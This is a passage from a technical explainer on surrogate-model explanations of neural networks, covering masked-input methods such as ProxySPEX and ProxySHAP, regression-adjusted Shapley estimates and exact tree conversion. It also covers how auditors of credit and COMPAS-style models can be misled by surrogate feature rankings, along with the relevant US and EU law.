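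Shuffling also gives the network unusual rows, so repeating the test with small changes is worthwhile. For the network with the extra term (x₁ − x₂)², shuffling gives scores of 13.6 for x₁ and 11.6 for x₂. Moving each feature up or down by 0.3, about the typical gap between x₁ and x₂, gives scores of 0.134 and 0.044. Both versions correctly show that this network uses x₂, but x₂'s score falls from 85% of x₁'s to a third of it. A forest needs many rows for the small-change version because its output changes only when a feature crosses a cut point.

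### Planting features that the network ignores

The direct test requires access to the network, which outside researchers lacked for COMPAS. It also requires inputs that can change separately, unlike the computed features in the essay-scoring study.

A planted test avoids both problems because the analyst trains a new network and knows in advance what it ignores:

1. Choose an input x that should matter, standardise it, and make an imperfect copy, 0.95·x + 0.31·e, where e is standardised random noise. The copy has a correlation of 0.95 with x.
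2. Create an identifier with many different values, such as a random customer number.
3. Train a network on the original inputs only. It never receives the copy or the identifier, so its reliance on both is exactly zero.
4. Train the surrogate on this network's outputs, and let it use the original inputs, the copy and the identifier.
5. Check where the two planted features rank, and repeat the test with new noise and new random seeds.

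Leaving the planted features out of the network is safer than including them and hoping training gives them no weight, because a network that received the copy would probably use it a little.

The two planted features test for different errors. If the identifier scores well above zero, the importance measure probably favours features with many values. If the copy scores well above zero, either the surrogate is using it in place of the original, or the measure is scoring it highly because it correlates with the original. A shadow feature can't reveal this second error. A customer number issued in order of joining would be a harder test than a random one, since it has many values and also correlates with account age.

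The copy's score also helps to interpret the real ranking. If the copy gets 20% of the original's importance, a real feature with a similar correlation and a similar share could be one that the real network ignores. The comparison is fairest when the new network is similar in size to the real one and the surrogate reaches about the same R². But passing the test doesn't prove that the surrogate's ranking for the real network is right, because that network may have learned a more complicated function.

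### Explanations of networks with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, ran a related test on networks they built as sums of smaller networks, each of which received only some of the features. Each smaller network's contribution to a prediction is its output, so they could compare explanations with the true contributions. When a smaller network combined several features, they compared its output with the total contribution that the explanation assigned to those features.

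One of the five methods tested, MAPLE, uses a tree ensemble. It ranks features by impurity importance and keeps those that help a linear model predict. To explain one prediction, it fits a linear model that gives more weight to rows the trees place in the same leaves as the input being explained. It learns from ordinary data, so it could make the same substitutions as a surrogate forest. Kernel SHAP, also tested, estimates Shapley values by querying the network on altered inputs.

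The next table gives the average cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions. A distance of 0 means the estimated proportions and signs are exactly right, and 1 means the two sets of contributions are unrelated.

| Data | MAPLE | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| Home credit applications | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.318 | 0.049 |

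MAPLE's most worrying error was on the Boston data, where it failed to detect that the network's price predictions depended on a feature calculated from the proportion of Black residents. An auditor who relied on MAPLE could have cleared a model that used race. Kernel SHAP closely recovered the feature's effect.

The comparison somewhat favours SHAP. SHAP values measure differences from an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer added the true average contributions back before scoring the SHAP values. They made no such adjustment for MAPLE. MAPLE explains single predictions with a linear model, so its errors don't all come from the trees.

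Carmichael and Scheirer also tested about 2,000 artificial formulas, some with unused features. Errors grew as they added features and interactions. But the features were all independent, so this test can't show whether a surrogate would assign importance to an unused copy of a feature. They point out that their framework can identify poor explanation methods but can't prove that a method is faithful for every model.

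### Surrogates trained on masked inputs

Analysts can also prevent substitutions by replacing the features with on/off switches. They take one input, such as a film review, hide random sets of words, and record the network's output for each version. The surrogate learns to predict that output from the list of visible words.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use this approach to find interactions between the parts of an input:

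1. Generate random masks in which each word has an equal chance of staying or disappearing, independently of the others. A placeholder replaces each hidden word.
2. Run the language model on every masked version and record a number, such as its score for a positive review.
3. Train gradient boosted trees to predict that number from the masks, using cross-validation to choose the settings.
4. Extract the interactions from the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of their tasks.
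5. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate the sizes of these interactions with a regression on the same data.

Interactions matter because a single score per word can hide a word's effect. Suppose a model's output is 2 when only "good" is visible, −2 when "not good" is visible, and 0 otherwise. Adding "good" raises the output by 2 if "not" is hidden and lowers it by 2 if "not" is visible. Its average effect is zero, so a ranking of single words would put "good" last even though the model uses it.

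For each set of words T, Butler and colleagues calculate a Fourier coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S)

where n is the number of words, the sum covers every possible set S of visible words, f(S) is the output for that set, and |S∩T| is the number of words that S and T share. For "not" and "good" together, this gives (0 − 0 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1. The coefficient for "good" alone is 0, and the one for "not" alone is 1.

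An input of 256 words has 2²⁵⁶ subsets, too many to query the model on, but a tree's coefficients can be computed from its structure. The algorithm starts at the leaves, where each leaf's value is its coefficient for the empty set. At a split on word i, it averages the two branches' coefficients for each set and assigns half their difference to the same set with i added. The surrogate's coefficients are the sums of these results over all the trees.

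Butler and colleagues chose boosted trees because interactions in language models tend to form hierarchies. If three words have a strong joint effect, pairs and single words from the group usually have strong effects too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one feature from each strong interaction were also among the strongest. Boosted trees can learn such patterns from few examples, and matched the model better than random forests did. The earlier argument for forests, that boosting can concentrate credit on one of several correlated features, is much weaker here because the masks are independent.

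### Results on four data sets

They tested the method on four tasks:

| Data set | Task | Parts hidden | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Movie Review | Classify reviews as positive or negative | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | Answer questions that require reasoning about a passage | 256–512 words | Llama |
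| MS-COCO | Match images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The ProxySPEX paper measured R² on 1,000 new masks for each input. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear regression that gives each part of the input one weight and sets many weights to zero. Its lead grew with the number of queries, because a linear model can't represent interactions however much data it has. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions.

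The number of queries is still high. The largest experiments used 8·n·log₂(n) masks for an input with n parts, which is 16,384 queries for one 256-word review.

In a second test, Butler and colleagues used each surrogate to choose a fixed number of parts whose removal should change the output most, then removed those parts and ran the real model. Removing the parts ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than removing those LASSO chose on all four data sets. This is stronger evidence than R² alone because it checks the surrogate's choices on the network.

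A similar check inside a Llama model treated 96 attention heads, components that combine information from different words, as the features. Researchers switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. A surrogate trained on these results then chose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the reduced model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those LASSO chose or with the best of 5,000 random sets.

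These gains depend on the hierarchy. Boosted trees performed poorly in simulations where strong interactions had no strong smaller parts. Butler and colleagues warn that interactions found with an unfaithful surrogate may not represent the model's reasoning.

### Why masks remove both biases

Independent masks remove correlation between the surrogate's features, even if two words almost always appear together in ordinary text. They also give every feature two values, so a tree can split on each feature in only one way. A useless feature can still look important by chance, but no feature has an advantage from having more values than another.

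The same idea works for tables. "On" means that a feature keeps its value in the row, and "off" means that a baseline value replaces it. Take a row in the running example with x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 1.5 and x₃ = −0.5, and use the average, 0, as the baseline. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ equal 1 when their features are on and 0 when they are off, the network's output is

1.5·z₁ − 0.2·z₃

The swapped surrogate would predict 1.5·z₂ − 0.2·z₃. Its R² against the network is 0.914 on ordinary rows but −0.97 on the masks. A surrogate trained on enough masks would therefore gain no accuracy by using z₂ in place of z₁.

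### What masking costs

Masking, like training on shuffled rows, moves the problem of unusual rows from the surrogate to the network. With x₁ on and x₂ off, the row above becomes x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, and the gap between the two values is almost five times as large as usual.

Text has the same problem, because a review with half its words missing is unlike almost anything people write, and a model may react to the placeholders as well as to the missing words. Nearly all masks of a 256-word review also keep between 104 and 152 words, so the surrogate has no training data close to the full review. A high R² on new masks of the same kind therefore doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate on the full text. The removal test partly addresses this because it starts from the complete input.

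In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) instead sample masks by first choosing how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choosing which ones. For a long text, about a tenth of the masks keep more than 90% of the words. The drawback is that any two switches have a correlation of about 1/3, because a mask that keeps one word is more likely to keep others. The correlation is modest and the same for every pair, so it doesn't favour any particular substitution.

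Masking also explains only one input at a time, so a ranking for the whole network requires averaging the absolute scores over many inputs, each with its own masks. For 1,000 reviews of 256 words, that would take about 16 million queries at the rate above. A global ranking also makes more sense for tables than for reviews, because a column holds the same feature in every row, while the word at a given position changes from review to review.

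### Correcting the surrogate with the network's outputs

A surrogate trained on masks still makes errors, but the network's outputs can be used to correct the surrogate's Shapley values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) does this using the fact that Shapley values add across functions. Because the network's output equals the surrogate's output plus the gap between them, the network's Shapley values equal the surrogate's plus those of the gap.

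For the row with x₁ = x₂ = 1.5, suppose a poorly trained surrogate splits the weight equally between x₁ and x₂. Both models treat x₃ the same way, so we can leave it out of the example.

| Features kept | Network | Surrogate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The surrogate's Shapley values are 0.75 for each feature. Adding x₁ first changes the gap by 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and adding it second changes the gap by 0 − (−0.75) = 0.75, so the average is 0.75. The same calculation for x₂ gives −0.75. Adding these to the surrogate's values gives corrected values of 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 for x₁ and 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 for x₂, which are exactly right.

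With many features, the analyst can't evaluate every subset and has to estimate the gap's Shapley values from a sample of m subsets:

Corrected value(i) = φᵢ(g) + (1/m) Σ [f(S) − g(S)] · wᵢ(S)

Here φᵢ(g) is the surrogate's Shapley value for feature i, and f(S) and g(S) are the outputs of the network and the surrogate for subset S. The weight wᵢ(S) is p(|S| − 1)/D(S) if S contains feature i and −p(|S|)/D(S) if it doesn't. D(S) is the probability of drawing S, |S| is the number of features in S, and p(s) = 1/(n·C(n−1, s)), where C(n−1, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the other n − 1 features.

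In the example, p is ½. If each of the four subsets has a probability of ¼, the weights are 2 and −2. For x₁, the four possible draws contribute 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.75. Without a surrogate, the same formula applied to the network's outputs gives 0, 3, 0 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Even this bad surrogate halves the standard deviation, so a given precision takes a quarter as many queries. A better surrogate would leave smaller gaps and reduce the number further.

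The surrogate should be corrected with subsets it wasn't trained on. Trees fit their training data closely, so the gaps between the surrogate and the network are too small on that data, and the correction is too weak. Witter and colleagues divide the subsets into ten parts, train ten surrogates that each leave out one part, correct each surrogate with the part it left out, and average the results. This makes the estimates unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over repeated samples. With trees, using every subset for both training and correction ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large.

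### How accurate the corrected values are

For data sets with fewer than 30 features, Witter and colleagues trained neural networks and calculated their exact Shapley values by running them on every subset of features. They compared tree-based estimates directly with these values. The next table gives the squared error relative to the squared size of the true values, in millionths, with 40 queries per feature.

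| Data set | Corrected trees | Leverage SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Permutation SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | 17 | 543 | 1,570 | 4,260 |
| Forest fires | 29 | 79 | 70 | 233 |
| Real estate | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bike sharing | 620 | 1,910 | 2,810 | 5,870 |

The other three methods also query the network. Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP fit linear models to the outputs, while Permutation SHAP adds features in random orders. The trees had the lowest error on three of the four data sets. Their largest error, on bike sharing, corresponds to about 2.5% of the size of the true values. For a network with 12 inputs, 40 queries per feature comes to 480 queries, compared with 4,096 for an exact answer.

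With few queries, the trees fit badly and lose this advantage. Witter and colleagues report that, with up to five queries per feature, ProxySPEX does better than Kernel SHAP but their own tree method does worse than both. ProxySPEX has no correction step, so more queries can't remove the error from keeping only the largest interactions.

Thies and colleagues extended the correction to interactions in a method called ProxySHAP. They also replaced the Fourier extraction with a formula that adds up contributions from the leaves. Fourier extraction can produce up to 4ᵈ coefficients for a tree of depth d. At depth 10, that is about a million coefficients for a tree with at most 1,024 leaves.

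Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP generally had lower error than competing methods, often by a factor of ten or more. In the tests on tabular data, the model under study was often itself a set of boosted trees, which could favour a tree surrogate. But ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks for tables, images and text. The tests used exact answers computed from every subset of features only for problems with up to 25 features. For larger problems, they used models whose structure gives the answer, or indirect tests.

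The correction doesn't always help. It usually improved scores for single features, but the random error it adds grows quickly for interactions. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions among k features, the variance of the estimated correction is at most proportional to

nᵏ⁻¹ / m

where k is at least 2, n is the number of features and m is the number of queries. With 100 features, interactions among three features therefore need about 100 times as many queries as pairs for the same bound. They recommend the correction for problems with fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For CLIP, with 60 to 72 image patches and words, it took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

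In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) skip the correction and use the trees' Shapley values directly to divide credit among people who supplied training images. The researchers note that the remaining error comes from the trees' prediction errors on unseen subsets.

A similar correction could work for reliance. The analyst calculates the surrogate's score on many shuffled rows without querying the network, then runs both models on a smaller sample and adds the average of the network's squared change minus the surrogate's. If the surrogate splits the weight equally, it gives x₂ a score of 0.5. The network's output doesn't change when x₂ is shuffled, so the average difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the corrected score is 0. These papers don't test this version, and it saves queries only if the two models' changes are similar in most rows.

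### Converting the network into an equivalent tree

An analyst who has the network's weights can convert the network into a tree that makes the same predictions, instead of correcting a surrogate. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this called RENTT. The conversion is exact for networks whose hidden units are piecewise linear. The most common type, ReLU, outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

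Once it is clear which units are on, such a network is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The tree therefore tests one unit at each level and stores a linear formula in each leaf. For example, the network

x₁ + 0.4·x₃ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

has one ReLU unit. Its tree has a single test, whether x₁ − x₂ is above 0. If so, the leaf's formula is 2·x₁ − x₂ + 0.4·x₃, and otherwise it is x₁ + 0.4·x₃. The tree shows exactly where the network uses x₂ and with what weight, with no fidelity error at all.

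The difficulty is the tree's size, because each ReLU unit can double the number of leaves. A network with 12 hidden units can produce a tree with 4,096 leaves, and one with 96 can produce a tree with about 8 × 10²⁸. RENTT builds only the branches that rows in the data reach, so it can handle much larger networks. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that 10,000 hidden units would still need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

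Leaving out branches also limits the guarantee. The tree matches the network exactly on the rows used to build it, but a new row may need a missing branch, which the analyst would have to go back to the network to add. Shuffled rows are especially likely to need one. Monke and colleagues also derive the conversion for networks that process images and sequences, but their software handles only fully connected ones. Smooth hidden units such as tanh require an approximation, and a closer approximation makes the tree much larger.

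Even a complete tree is hard to read, because each test can combine every input. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this and summarise the tree with two kinds of score. A feature's effect is its weight in a leaf, and its contribution is that weight times the feature's value. On a network trained to compute 4·a + b + 0.001·c, the effects closely matched the coefficients 4, 1 and 0.001.

Both scores can differ from the network's reliance on a feature. A contribution depends on where the feature's scale places zero, so changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit can change its rank. The effect for the whole network averages positive and negative weights, so a network that computes |x| could get an average effect of zero even though it depends entirely on x. Both global scores also count every leaf equally, whether it holds one row or thousands.

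Monke and colleagues treat their scores as the ground truth and compare them with those from SAGE, which measures how much each feature improves a model's predictions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no systematic agreement, the agreement was 0.86 on a diabetes data set, 0.11 on California house prices and −0.44 on forest cover types. SAGE's scores may contain errors, but the rankings probably disagree partly because the two methods measure different things.

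An analyst who only wants to know which inputs matter near each row doesn't need to build the tree. In a ReLU network, a leaf's weights are the gradient of the output before any final transformation, or the rate at which that output changes with each input. Standard neural-network software can calculate this gradient directly for each row. In the running example, the gradient is 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.4 for x₃ in every row, which gives the correct order.

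## Using a surrogate ranking in an audit

An auditor often wants to know whether a network uses a protected feature, such as an applicant's race, or a stand-in for one, such as a postcode. A surrogate's ranking can lead the auditor to conclude that the network uses a protected feature when it uses only a correlate, or to clear a network that does use the protected feature.

### Two wrong conclusions about a lender

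Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. They belong to two groups, and the law forbids the lender to consider which group an applicant belongs to. Group and income are correlated:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 |
| Group B | 100 | 400 |

One lender's network approves everyone with a high income and never receives the applicant's group. The auditor's file contains each applicant's group and the network's decision, but not income. A surrogate trained on this file approves group A and rejects group B, which matches the network's decisions for 800 of the 1,000 applicants. Group is the surrogate's most important feature, so the auditor wrongly accuses the lender of using it.

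Another lender's network approves group A, rejects group B and ignores income. This time the file contains income but not group, perhaps because the lender deleted protected features before sharing the file. The surrogate approves people with high incomes and again matches the network for 800 applicants. Income ranks first and group doesn't appear, so the auditor wrongly clears the lender.

Both surrogates have a fidelity of 80%, so the auditor can't detect either mistake from fidelity but can detect both by querying the networks. If the auditor changes each applicant's group and keeps income fixed, no decisions change at the first lender and all 1,000 change at the second.

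The first lender may still have a problem, because it approves 80% of group A and only 20% of group B. The auditor can calculate this gap from the decisions without a surrogate. Whether a network uses group is a separate question from whether its decisions favour one group. Tan and colleagues point out that removing race from a model's inputs doesn't prevent racial bias, because the model can learn the bias through correlated features such as income and education. Removing race also makes the bias harder to find, because the bias is then spread over many features.

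Even a perfectly accurate ranking can lead an auditor to clear a network that uses a protected feature. Suppose income moves a network's credit score with a standard deviation of 15 points. The network also subtracts 30 points from applicants who both belong to a protected group and have a short credit history. If 20% of applicants belong to the group and 5% have a short history, independently of each other, shuffling group membership gives a mean squared change of

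2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 30² = 14.4

Income's importance is 2 × 15² = 450. Group membership therefore has about 3% of income's importance and could easily fall near the bottom of a long ranking, although it lowers the scores of 1% of all applicants by 30 points each. A low rank means that a feature has little effect on average, but the network may still use it.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known real case concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts reoffending. The reasoning from surrogate to model was the same, although COMPAS isn't a neural network and the surrogate was a regression, not a tree ensemble.

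In 2016, ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists fitted a logistic regression that predicted the scores from defendants' age, criminal history, sex, race and other features. Race had a statistically significant weight, and the journalists concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. They also found that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants.

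Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the finding in its *Response to ProPublica*, alleging several errors, including misspecified regression models. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the investigation relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

ProPublica itself reported that COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none of which asks about race. The weight on race therefore couldn't show that the formula used race directly. It was still unclear whether some of the questions acted as stand-ins for race, such as the one about whether a defendant's parent was ever sent to jail or prison.

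### Reconstructing the effect of age

ProPublica's published regression sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it did not assume a straight-line effect of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) mistakenly argued that it did in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. The effect of age still matters to the dispute, and Northpointe's documentation does imply a straight line, because it describes the score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence.

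To test the documented formula, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. They reasoned that some people of almost every age have no criminal history or other risk factors, so these people's scores should show the effect of age alone. The lowest general reoffending scores followed a curve, falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

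Three age bands can't follow such a curve exactly, because they treat everyone within a band alike. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones. If that was also true within the bands, the regression could have attributed some of age's effect to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained four kinds of model, with and without race as an input, to predict what was left. The next table gives the typical error of each model.

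| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, there was one without it that was almost as accurate. Rudin and colleagues therefore argue that an accurate model with a weight on race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race. They suggest that any dependence is weak after accounting for age and criminal history.

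The first conclusion is sound, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by between 1.5% and 3%. The comparison also measures the information race adds beyond the other features, instead of how much COMPAS relies on race. If COMPAS used a stand-in for race that the other features could predict, adding race would barely help. Where race does help, it may be a proxy for questionnaire answers missing from the data, which included none of the 22 items on work, education and substance use.

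A rough treatment of age is probably not the only reason that surrogates for COMPAS give weight to race. Tan and colleagues' surrogate could fit a curve for age, yet it still gave weight to race. It assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than a matching model trained on real outcomes did.

Rudin and colleagues object that additive surrogates can use the available features to make up for missing ones. Tan and colleagues' test suggested that the data lacked something COMPAS uses. The same objection also limits any claim that COMPAS does not use stand-ins for race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify their reconstruction without the formula. Northpointe later replied that it was a mistake to read the formula in its guide as the exact calculation. That may explain why the age curve differs from the documentation.

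The difference in error rates doesn't identify the features behind COMPAS's scores either. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so a model can produce such differences without using race or most of the questionnaire. The differences might still be a good reason to object to COMPAS.

### A regulator who sees only a simple explanation

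Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) conclude in *Unpacking the Black Box* that a simplified explanation can be useful to a regulator if it focuses on the regulator's concern, although the COMPAS case might suggest that regulators should never rely on such explanations.

They model a lender that wants accurate predictions and a regulator that also wants something else, such as smaller differences between groups. The lender may use any model, but the regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen features. The regulator sets the weights in that regression, and the lender chooses the most accurate model that is consistent with them:

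lender's model = regulator's linear part + lender's preferred remainder

The remainder is whatever the regression can't capture, so the regulator can't control it. The regulator could instead require a linear model with only a few features and control that model completely.

Blattner and colleagues prove that the first policy is better for the regulator when

unexplained(L − R) < unexplained(R)

L is the lender's preferred model, R is the regulator's, and "unexplained" is the mean squared error of the best linear formula that uses the permitted features. So complex models are worth allowing when a few features describe the two parties' disagreement better than they could describe a good credit model. The result assumes that the regulator knows the data distribution and that both parties measure losses by squared error.

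The explanation should therefore use the features that best predict the disagreement. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, those are the features that best predict group membership. They may differ from the features that best summarise the model.

One of their examples has two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on a home. Suppose half the applicants have defaulted, 30% have the credit line, and both features have effects of the same size. Past default then accounts for more of the variation in scores, because its variance is 0.25 and the credit line's is 0.21. A generic explanation would therefore report past default, which doesn't help the regulator if its only disagreement with the lender is about the credit line.

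A surrogate's top-ten list shows the features that matter most on average, so the features an auditor is worried about may rank below the top ten.

### The test on credit-card data

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used boosted trees to predict repayment from 518 features, and each explanation used five features. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses and kept it out of the credit models. They approved everyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85%.

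| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Linear regression on five features | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Boosted trees, generic explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Both restricted tree models had smaller gaps than the five-feature regression and predicted repayment better. The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap in approval rates, but average predictions still differed by 4 points, so a different approval threshold could give a less favourable result.

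The generic and targeted explanations shared two features. The other three features in the generic explanation were mostly about past trouble with debt, such as the share of accounts that had ever been delinquent. The targeted explanation included the average credit limit on a person's cards, which is more closely related to unequal access to credit.

In a second test, where the regulator wanted the model to predict well in a recession, targeting the explanation made little difference. The mean squared error in the recession was 0.1555 with the targeted explanation and 0.1564 with the generic one, compared with 0.1778 for the unrestricted model. The features that predicted trouble in a recession were similar to those that predicted default in general, so the generic explanation already covered most of what concerned the regulator.

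These results support using explanations to control a model's outputs. A regression can capture much of the gap between groups in a model's predictions even if the regression's features are only stand-ins for those the model uses. Blattner and colleagues did not test whether the explanations identified the features their trees relied on, so their positive finding does not justify reading a surrogate's ranking as a list of the inputs the network relies on.

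Tan and colleagues audited another lending model, the risk ratings of the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. The ratings ran from 2 to 36, and the typical error in predicting them was 3.27 for a linear surrogate and 2.48 for a random forest. In actual repayments, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than in later years. The surrogate showed this pattern much more weakly, which could mean that Lending Club was slow to update its model during the housing crisis. But Tan and colleagues didn't know which features Lending Club used, so an auditor would still need to investigate this possibility.

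### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read directly. No explanation matches the original model perfectly, because one that did could replace it. A surrogate that closely matches a model's predictions can still use different features, as when it uses race to imitate a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Rudin recommends calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a term that would have accurately described ProPublica's regression.

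Rudin also argues that complex models are not necessarily more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A model with three rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

Blattner and colleagues find that a simple model performs much worse than a complex one, but their simple model had only five features. Their linear regression on all 518 features had a mean squared error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934, and closed about 85% of the gap between the five-feature model and the trees. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more features, not from letting them interact in complicated ways.

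A regression with 518 weights is hard to read, and correlated features can make the individual weights hard to interpret. But an auditor can look up the weight on any feature and know exactly how the model uses it, without a surrogate. Blattner and colleagues didn't test a carefully built interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, so their results don't refute her argument. When a lender relies on a surrogate to defend a complex network, an auditor can reasonably ask how much less accurate a readable model would be on the same data.

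### Are SHAP audits a coin flip?

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when acceptable models disagree, and they also derive a result about fairness audits. Suppose a credit model uses postcode and income, which are correlated with each other, and postcode is also correlated with race. An auditor flags the model if postcode has a higher mean absolute SHAP value than income. They show that if the two features are strongly correlated and have similar average importance across repeated trainings, an audit of one trained model will flag it with a probability of about one half. Two auditors who examine separately trained models would then disagree about half the time.

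This happens only when the features are very closely matched. The theorem's formal condition also allows pairs whose average importances differ by one standard deviation of the random variation between trainings. If that variation is normally distributed, such a pair has the same order in 84% of trainings, and two auditors disagree on the order about 27% of the time.

The paper's experiments also show how much depends on a close match. With a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models for each pair of true effects:

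| True effects of the two features | How often their order flipped |
|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 50.5% |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 47.9% |
| 1.10 and 0.90 | 0% |

Elsewhere, the paper estimates that the effects must differ by about 0.9, not 0.2, before their order becomes stable at this correlation, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

They also apply the argument to the notices lenders send to rejected applicants. If income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, the main reason listed may be income when the model is trained with one random seed and the debt ratio when it is trained with another. The main reason changed in 20% of cases at a correlation of 0.3, in none at 0.5 to 0.7, and in 28% at 0.9, so a table of correlations is not enough to predict which reasons will be unstable.

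All of this concerns models that a lender retrains. The network that refused a particular applicant has fixed weights, so its exact Shapley values don't depend on a random seed once the auditor has chosen the background data and the version of the calculation. An auditor who can query that network therefore doesn't have to treat the main reason for the refusal as random. If retraining changes the main reason, both notices may be correct, each for its own model.

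Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their SHAP values. That is a good way to study a lender's training procedure, but the average may not describe the network the lender used.

The theorem is still relevant if the lender retrains its network every few months, because last year's audit may not apply to this year's network.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The regulation does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons, and it neither approves nor bans surrogate models by name. But reasons taken from a surrogate would be inaccurate if they included a factor the lender's network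 doesn't use, even if the surrogate had high fidelity.

A global ranking is also the wrong kind of evidence for such a notice. Income may be the most important feature across all applicants, but the network may have refused one applicant because of a recent default. The lender needs reasons for that decision and should check them against the network.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

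The Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method or specify whether a surrogate is acceptable. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable SHAP rankings are among the circumstances providers must disclose, but this is their interpretation of the Act.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and the later covers AI built into regulated products.

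### What an auditor should ask to see

Organisations can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, warn. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that someone outside the organisation can check, starting with the network itself:

| Item to request | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| The version of the network in use, its full list of inputs, and a sample of past decisions to reproduce | The explanation describes an old or different network, or blames a feature the network never receives |
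| The surrogate's full list of features, with protected features included for the test | A permitted feature takes the place of a protected one, or the reverse |
| The number of rows, the smallest leaf size, and the number of distinct values for each feature | A feature ranks highly because it has many values |
| The exact importance measure, and whether it uses the network's outputs or the real outcomes | The ranking measures association or unique information instead of reliance, or misses a feature that affects decisions without improving accuracy |
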